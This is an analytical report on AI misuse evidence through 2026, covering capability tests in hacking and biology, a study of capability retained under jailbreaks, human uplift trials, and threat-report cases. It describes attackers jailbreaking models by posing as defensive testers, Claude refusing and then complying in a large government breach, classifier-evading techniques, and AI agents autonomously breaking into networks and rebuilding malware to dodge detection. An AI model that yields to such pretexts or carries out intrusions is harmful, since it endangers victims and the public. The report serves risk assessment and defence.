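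Besides the benchmarks, OpenAI relied on long tests against real products. Its security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

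Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its own browser test ran with one of the browser's main defences switched off. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the two companies used different targets and OpenAI may have let the model work for longer. But the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published evidence for it comes mainly from two products that it doesn't name.

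Zero Energy provided support for the second condition three months later. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating because the models devised a new attack on a hardened network from a high-level goal. The head start and the absence of human defenders weaken that support, but a model has to meet only one of the two conditions.

### Biology

Models passed human experts earlier in biology than in cybersecurity, at least on written tests. AISI gave specialists, most of them with doctorates, more than 280 open-ended biology questions, and they scored 38%. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the specialists, or about 61%. In late 2024, models began to write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) that AISI's graders judged workable, and laboratory tests confirmed this for a selection of them. Models were also up to 90% better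 than experts at advising on failed experiments.

OpenAI's test results for Astra are more mixed. For three of the four tests below, the expert score is one that about a fifth of experts reach or exceed. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on its score by counting every refusal as correct.

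| Test | Expert score | Astra | Astra, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much less in biology than in hacking. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 66.5%. Astra was better at agentic work. When it rebuilt biological AI models from research papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran four tests of skills needed to design new biological agents, and Astra fell short of the Critical threshold on all of them. Its biology rating stayed at "High", one level below Critical.

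The models' biological ability may therefore have grown more slowly than their cyber ability during 2026, although their scores on some of the older tests are so close to the maximum that further gains could go undetected. Only trials with people, not these scores, can show whether a novice with a model can do the laboratory work.

### Does a jailbroken model keep its ability?

Capability tests show an attacker's gain only if the jailbreak leaves the model's ability intact. A jailbreak that forces a model to decode a disguised request, or to follow pages of strange instructions, might make it worse at the task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

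The performance a model loses when jailbroken could be an extra obstacle to agentic misuse, especially in the long projects that serious misuse usually requires. If the attacker has to disguise every step, and each disguise makes a mistake slightly more likely, the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 100 steps in a row about 90% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its reliability to 99% per step, it completes all 100 only 37% of the time. OpenAI takes this loss into account when it rates how severe a cyber jailbreak is.

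In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much capability five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional red-teamers and bounty hunters, and 19 disguised the text with some kind of code. The researchers used harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, so that they could compare each model's score with and without the jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and test.

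The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the most capable, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. More capable models lose less partly because they are better at decoding disguised text. For example, Opus 4.5 easily decoded some codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

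Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that relied most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on memory. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they used only five tests, which also differed in subject and length. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, some of the same jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. The model in that experiment was a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse, so refusals are unlikely to explain the drop. The result supports the idea that jailbreaks reduce performance more on long tasks, but the researchers hadn't adapted the jailbreaks to agentic work, as a serious attacker would.

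An average over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor guide to how well the one an attacker chooses would work. Most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Some complicated codes still got through more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Defenders hope for this trade-off, in which stronger classifiers force attackers to use disguises that make the model less useful. The automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 avoided the trade-off. On the three models with classifiers, it got 92–100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests through and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. For Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, the loss was 2%. Versions that got past the classifier more often did no more damage to the model's answers.

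The study may understate or overstate how much capability jailbreaks remove. A real attacker has no answer key, and so can't reliably pick the best of ten ways to ask. All five models come from one company, and the researchers had to assume that a jailbreak affects harmful and harmless questions in the same way. They still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. OpenAI's CyberGym test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports that advice for agentic work, since a strong jailbreak barely changed the score.

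Even a large loss of capability may not protect a target if attempts are cheap. Suppose a jailbreak reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy from 100% to 60%, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones. The average cost of a success would rise from $168 to $280. The added cost would matter less than the added risk of detection, since each extra run gives the developer's monitoring and the target's defenders another chance to detect the attacker.

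## Controlled trials with human users

A model that beats specialists on written biology questions may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Researchers measure how much it helps such a person by running uplift trials. They give some participants a model and others only ordinary resources, usually the internet, then compare how well the two groups do at a safe stand-in for a dangerous task, such as making a harmless virus. If participants are assigned at random, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a large difference in success is probably due to the model.

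In biology, models have helped beginners a great deal with written tasks and much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

### Written and computer-based biology tasks

AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, a procedure for obtaining live virus. A protocol was infeasible if it lacked any essential component. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used frontier models as for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI doesn't say how many people took part or which models they used.

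Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the chance. The practical effect depends on how well people did without a model, which AISI doesn't report. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean about 20% of the model group did. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, it would mean 54% of the model group did.

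A trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, produced a similar figure. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited two groups of biology novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long coding or design task each, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

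With models, participants had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and their accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model can replace a virologist.

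The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices using models. Many participants evidently either didn't get a model's best answer or didn't trust it when they did. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Models gave no measurable help with a long virology design task, on which the internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others. Still, it suggests that a model can help much less when the comparison group already has a good source.

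### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of the models, o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

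Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was harmless. The researchers gave them goals, safety training and an equipped laboratory, but no instructions, so participants had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

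The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have greatly reduced the chance of success, more than doubled it, or made no difference.

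The result is imprecise because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, they would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Results for the separate tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The model group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion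 rate on 21 of them.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that models help at all. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit. A benefit as large as the one in the written trials is unlikely, even after accounting for those trials reporting odds instead of probabilities.

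AISI's account of its own laboratory work is more worrying. In internal studies, it found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI doesn't give success rates or say how a group without models did. Persistent people may also ask a model more questions and succeed more often, whether or not the answers help. In cell culture, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded.

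### Why gains on paper can shrink at the bench

Part of the explanation is that experts write most biology tests and include all the relevant details in precise technical language. A novice whose cells are dying has to decide which details matter, describe them and judge whether the answer makes sense. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images.

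The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't easily catch. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble DNA, they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but requested the right ones about as often.

Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to convey in text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising when they look unhealthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so the internet group already had one of the best available sources for learning manual technique, which left less for a model to add. Between the second week and the eighth, people who used models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that a model would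 have helped them.

Time and repeated attempts may narrow the gap further. A written test usually scores a participant's plan, so people who start with a better plan score higher. Participants at Active Site could attempt each task as often as they liked, and they got some test results within a day, so someone who started with a poor plan could find and correct the mistake. This would explain why models got people through the early steps faster without clearly increasing the number who finished.

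A written plan can also earn a high score despite a single error that would ruin the experiment, because graders can give marks for each correct step.

### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic therefore counted critical errors directly when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group used a version of the model without its usual refusals.

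| Model | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 4 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview, working alone as an agent | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

People using Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had one less day or because the groups were so small. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is about the same size as that apparent decline, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors alone as with a trained biologist, which suggests that the biologists caught few of its mistakes.

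Even experts with a perfect protocol would find this kind of virus difficult to recover, a problem Anthropic calls the "protocol-to-execution gap". In a separate exercise, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders did not judge any plan to be both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. Because there was no comparison group without the model, the exercise measured the quality of the plans but not how much the model improved them.

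In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. A comparison group of three is too small to be reliable. In biology, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

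The strongest result for Mythos 5 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

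Every team had the model, so the exercise shows how much specialist knowledge still mattered with a model's help. If both kinds of team were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that non-specialists were better, but it is consistent with the model making up for much of the specialists' advantage.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three non-specialist teams, though the graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. The specialists could still spot technical problems that the model missed. In weapons-related tests of the same model, people who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors into their plans. The novices at Active Site had the same difficulty,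 so trained people still have an advantage when using the model.

### The few trials in hacking

Randomised trials of hacking are rarer than trials in biology. The main hacking trial is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND to study attackers below expert level. The researchers divided 157 participants equally between groups with and without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to attempt three multi-step attacks from start to finish.

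Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. AI had its largest effect on the easiest attack, where it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the novices' gain came on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices enough basic skill, or enough motivation, to get started.

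The trial ended in January 2026, and by April newer models had surpassed its results. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, solved each of the same challenges in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The researchers used simple prompts that drew on no real cybersecurity knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

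The participants in the original trial had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out themselves. An agent does both jobs, so a user's lack of skill matters much less. However, the researchers ran the agent themselves and didn't repeat the trial with novices. The retest therefore shows that the agent could do the work, but not that novices could have used it, although most probably could have. At least one model also benefited from progress that another had already made on the target, which saved it time and money.

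Evidence from outside randomised trials is mixed. EURECOM (2025), a French research institute, reported that AI helped novices understand compiled programs about as well as experts did. It warned against using AI to look for vulnerabilities in them, because false alarms made people perform worse. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which experienced teams did better with AI agents and less skilled teams did worse. This is the opposite of what RAND found, but only 120 of the 1,078 teams used agents, and because they were not assigned at random, they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

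### What participants experienced of the safeguards

In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient. Safeguards may therefore partly explain why the uplift in this trial was small, but Claude Code later succeeded on the same challenges, which suggests that the limited ability of the trial's models mattered too.

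Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of models in biology. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The figure comes from a language model's analysis of what participants wrote, and those who never mentioned safeguards may not have encountered any. Participants were also answering test questions, not openly asking for a weapon, and some had red-teaming experience. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safety rules than its earlier models. The finding does show that ordinary refusals did not stop most of these users from getting a great deal of help with dual-use biology.

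Active Site's participants used models with safety classifiers switched off, and Anthropic also removed the usual refusals for most of its trials. The results therefore describe what someone might gain after getting past at least some of the safeguards. None of the trials compared a group using a model with safeguards to a group using the same model without them. Such a comparison would measure how much uplift the safeguards remove, which matters more to the public than the number of refusals.

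### Reassuring and worrying interpretations

The Active Site trial made the work easier than it would be for a criminal. Participants had a working laboratory, a supply of materials and no need to hide. They could do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. About 94% of participants still failed to complete the core tasks, and access to some of the best models of the time didn't noticeably change that. A sceptic could conclude that models' high scores on biology tests are weak evidence of danger from novices, because novices are held back by a lack of manual skill.

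The same results are more worrying to someone who expects many people to try. Nine beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks of half-days, five of them without any model. Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiply the success rate on these tasks by 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 1,000 similar people tried, about 66 would succeed with the internet alone and 87 with models, though the second figure could be from 45 to 155. None of them would have made a weapon, but more people would have some of the skills needed to make one.

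The models tested are also out of date. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025 and had GPT-5 for only the last part of the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, interfaces and people's skill in using them will all improve. The RAND retest shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. Laboratory results may stay valid longer, because an AI agent can't do the bench work and models' test scores rose less in biology than in hacking during 2026.

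Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices. They already have the manual skills that the Active Site participants lacked, and they are better at recognising a model's mistakes, so an improved plan could help them more. Sceptics reply that few trained biologists want to cause a catastrophe and that biologists need a model less than novices do. These trials cannot settle the question, because the biologists in Anthropic's trials only wrote plans and the participants who did laboratory work were novices.

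## Recorded misuse of deployed models

Uplift trials use volunteers doing safe tasks, so most evidence about people who intend harm comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned, and from security firms that investigate break-ins. Together, they describe criminals and government spies using ordinary commercial models to break into well over a hundred organisations. In biology, they describe some worrying research but no attack.

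### Who misuses models, and for what

Much recorded misuse is fraud and propaganda. Of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), three are about scams, four about covert influence operations and one about "virtual targeting". A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that offenders mostly added AI to methods they already used.

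Models let such operations grow very large, but a large output doesn't always do much harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. A Chinese company did more damage with its dating apps, where more than 4,700 AI personas posing as real people exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users in two weeks.

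Most hackers who misuse models use them to prepare attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The cases that make the news therefore aren't typical, and Anthropic says the same of the cases in its September 2026 report.

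### Two campaigns in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its agent Claude Code to steal data and extort money from organisations in several countries. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker hit them within about a month.

Besides writing code, the agent chose which data to take, then studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, according to The Hacker News (2025). The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, though victims are not known to have paid these sums. Anthropic found the operation among its users, banned the accounts and tightened its filters.

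Anthropic called the operation sophisticated, but the person behind it may not have been skilled. By September 2026, the company had concluded that a sophisticated attack was no longer a reliable sign of a skilled attacker, because the model might have supplied the skill.

The attackers in the second campaign had much greater resources. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded at a few. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive testing.

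Claude independently carried out 80% to 90% of the cyberattack operation, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. If that figure refers to labour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The figure doesn't mean Claude made the same share of the important decisions.

Guru and colleagues counted 30 hacking techniques used by the group, about as many as each of dozens of accounts that they rated medium risk. But they gave this group the maximum risk score because it had built a system in which Claude linked the stages of an attack and decided what to do next. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

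### The Mexican breach and Russian espionage

The largest well-documented case of 2026, by number of records stolen, is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The attacker took 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records*. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the first figure must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

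Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered the breach and recovered forensic evidence of the attacker's methods. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to explore networks, run commands, develop exploits and analyse the stolen data, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The attacker also used manual techniques, and so was probably not a complete beginner. Accounts of Gambit's findings differ on whether the attacker was one person or a small group.

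TechBriefly's *195 million Mexican taxpayer records exposed in Claude driven breach* (2026) reports that Claude refused the attacker's requests at first but eventually complied. Its safeguards delayed the theft but didn't prevent it. The attacker also used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, so doing this much damage didn't require the newest models.

A Russian espionage operation stole fewer records, though what it took was probably more valuable. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority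 in North Africa.

The operators were skilled and used AI at every stage to work faster, though people still chose each target. When a security product recognised their malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders normally gain some time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to make new ones. Automated rebuilding could remove most of that time. Anthropic identified the operation through its use of Claude. In July 2026, Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods, which reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi.

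Four other operations in Anthropic's report involved attackers with very different skills and motives:

| Attackers | Targets | What the AI did | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Explored each system, then wrote and ran scripts until it had the data | More than a terabyte stolen from one company; data on about 200 customers of another |
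| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for new software flaws around the clock | Student and citizen records stolen; several new flaws found in a major security product |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Travel and finance companies, then about 30 AI companies | Tested websites and exploited flaws without supervision | 26 gigabytes taken from one victim; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
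| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, mainly political parties, media and think-tanks | Helped write an exploit and managed other AI agents | Access to at least 14; about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

The hacktivist's campaign is the best evidence that AI can do the work of a team. One person broke into a third of the targets and built a searchable site that exposed supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic judges that such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert estimate rather than a comparison with what the same person achieved without AI.

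### How much people still do

Google's descriptions of attacks changed quickly during 2026. In April, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company's analysts had not yet widely observed fully agentic attacks on a mass scale. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. Google thinks it may have prevented the mass attack the exploit was intended for. By September, a criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, CyberInsider reported.

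In November, Google described what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watched for security patches to widely used software, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and used it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. People built the system and gave it a purpose, so "fully automated" refers only to the intrusions.

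These first cases also don't show how common such attacks are. Another investigation the previous month gives a better idea of their scale and cost. An attacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The agents' use of DeepSeek and Claude models cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per breach, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026).

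About 92% of the attempts failed, but they cost about $4 each on average, so the attacker could afford the failures. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker had taken (*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, 2026), and Deere said it had dealt with the incident.

More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper, so organisations that were once too small or too much trouble become worth attacking. People have generally still chosen the targets, reviewed what the agents collected and turned it into money.

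### Signs that safeguards make a difference

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The offenders used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Effective safeguards would produce this result, but there are other explanations. Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for less than three of the nine months the cases cover. Only approved users had access to Mythos. Attackers who could do what they wanted with an older model had little reason to try to get past stricter safeguards. Some misuse of Fable may also have gone undetected.

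In one biology case, a researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, much less than a newer model would have given. The safeguards appear to have reduced Claude's contribution to the research but did not end it.

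In another case, the classifiers did not block a customer of an unauthorised reseller from using Opus 5 to write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The work took about an hour. The project involved weakening a virus, which has medical value, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

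Anthropic presents its five biology cases as evidence that state-linked researchers in countries where it offers no service covertly use Claude for research with both peaceful and military applications. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. The cases do strengthen the argument for trusted access in biology.

Bans can be short-lived. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and later changed the platform to route biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would probably refuse them.

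Stolen access is even harder to stop. Companies that build on Claude connect their software to it with digital keys, which criminals steal and sell. Someone using a stolen key gets free computing power, and their activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month. Anthropic's account monitoring and identity checks are much less useful when the account belongs to an innocent company.

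### Critics of the reports

Many security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's November 2025 report. They complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can use to look for the same attacker in their own networks. Without these, outsiders could not check most of the company's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such reliable work from models that so often refuse or fail other users.

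Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism by giving indicators of compromise for several of the cases in its September 2026 report. Evidence from outside the AI companies also makes it much harder to deny that agents can carry out real attacks. Gambit recovered material from the Mexican breach. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) reported finding more than 20 exposed control panels for Cairn, an open-source tool that directs AI agents. Malicious operators were probably running the panels, and he could watch some of the attacks as they happened, including the one on Deere. Reuters identified the victims of that campaign through its own review of the hacker's activity.

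Another objection is that Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and has commercial and political reasons to publish dramatic ones. A report about a powerful criminal agent also advertises the model's power, and it could support the argument of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that governments may need to restrict open-weight models.

The reports are also weak evidence of uplift, because they have no comparison group. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says defenders can now assume that all attackers use AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If so, an attacker's use of AI doesn't show that the attack depended on it. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before agents could help. Most of the attacks in Anthropic's report relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and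 unpatched software. The attackers' speed and the number of victims one person could handle are stronger evidence of uplift.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, many people expected AI to enable a mass attack through two newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026). PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026).

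By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026). Google later gave one possible reason. Hundreds of supposed exploits had appeared within days, but most didn't work and AI had probably written them, Otto reported on 16 November. Models can produce exploits that look plausible much more easily than ones that work on real websites.

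The emergency response may also have prevented attacks, since website owners had an unusually strong reason to install the patch quickly. Some attackers may have broken in quietly and waited, so five days without reports of mass exploitation doesn't prove there was none. Still, the case counts against the idea that any serious flaw now leads to mass exploitation within days. It is weaker evidence about obscure software, whose users may not hear about a flaw for months.

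### Is misuse increasing?

The 832 banned accounts provide the best published data on a trend. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. The banned users also shifted towards activities that imply they were already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts.

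Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In a hypothetical example, 600 lower-risk and 400 higher-risk accounts misuse a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 300 of the lower-risk accounts (50%) and 150 of the higher-risk ones (37.5%), so a third of the accounts it catches are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 300 lower-risk accounts, but improved detection lets it catch 380 higher-risk ones (95%). The higher-risk share of caught accounts rises to 56%, although misuse hasn't changed.

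Better detection could explain the whole increase only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts relative to lower-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, so at least part of the increase is probably real. But the 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic had enough detail to classify, and the percentages would also shift if it changed which cases it investigated thoroughly. The study can't show how many people misuse Claude, or what fraction of all users they are.

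Google's count of exploited zero-days is independent of AI companies' bans. Otto reports that it averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August. If such flaws were discovered independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a single campaign can use several flaws, which makes extreme months more common.

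August may prove exceptional, and the count doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Attackers may be using AI to find more flaws, which would mean that misuse had increased. But defenders may also be using it to notice more attacks, which would raise the count even if misuse had not increased.

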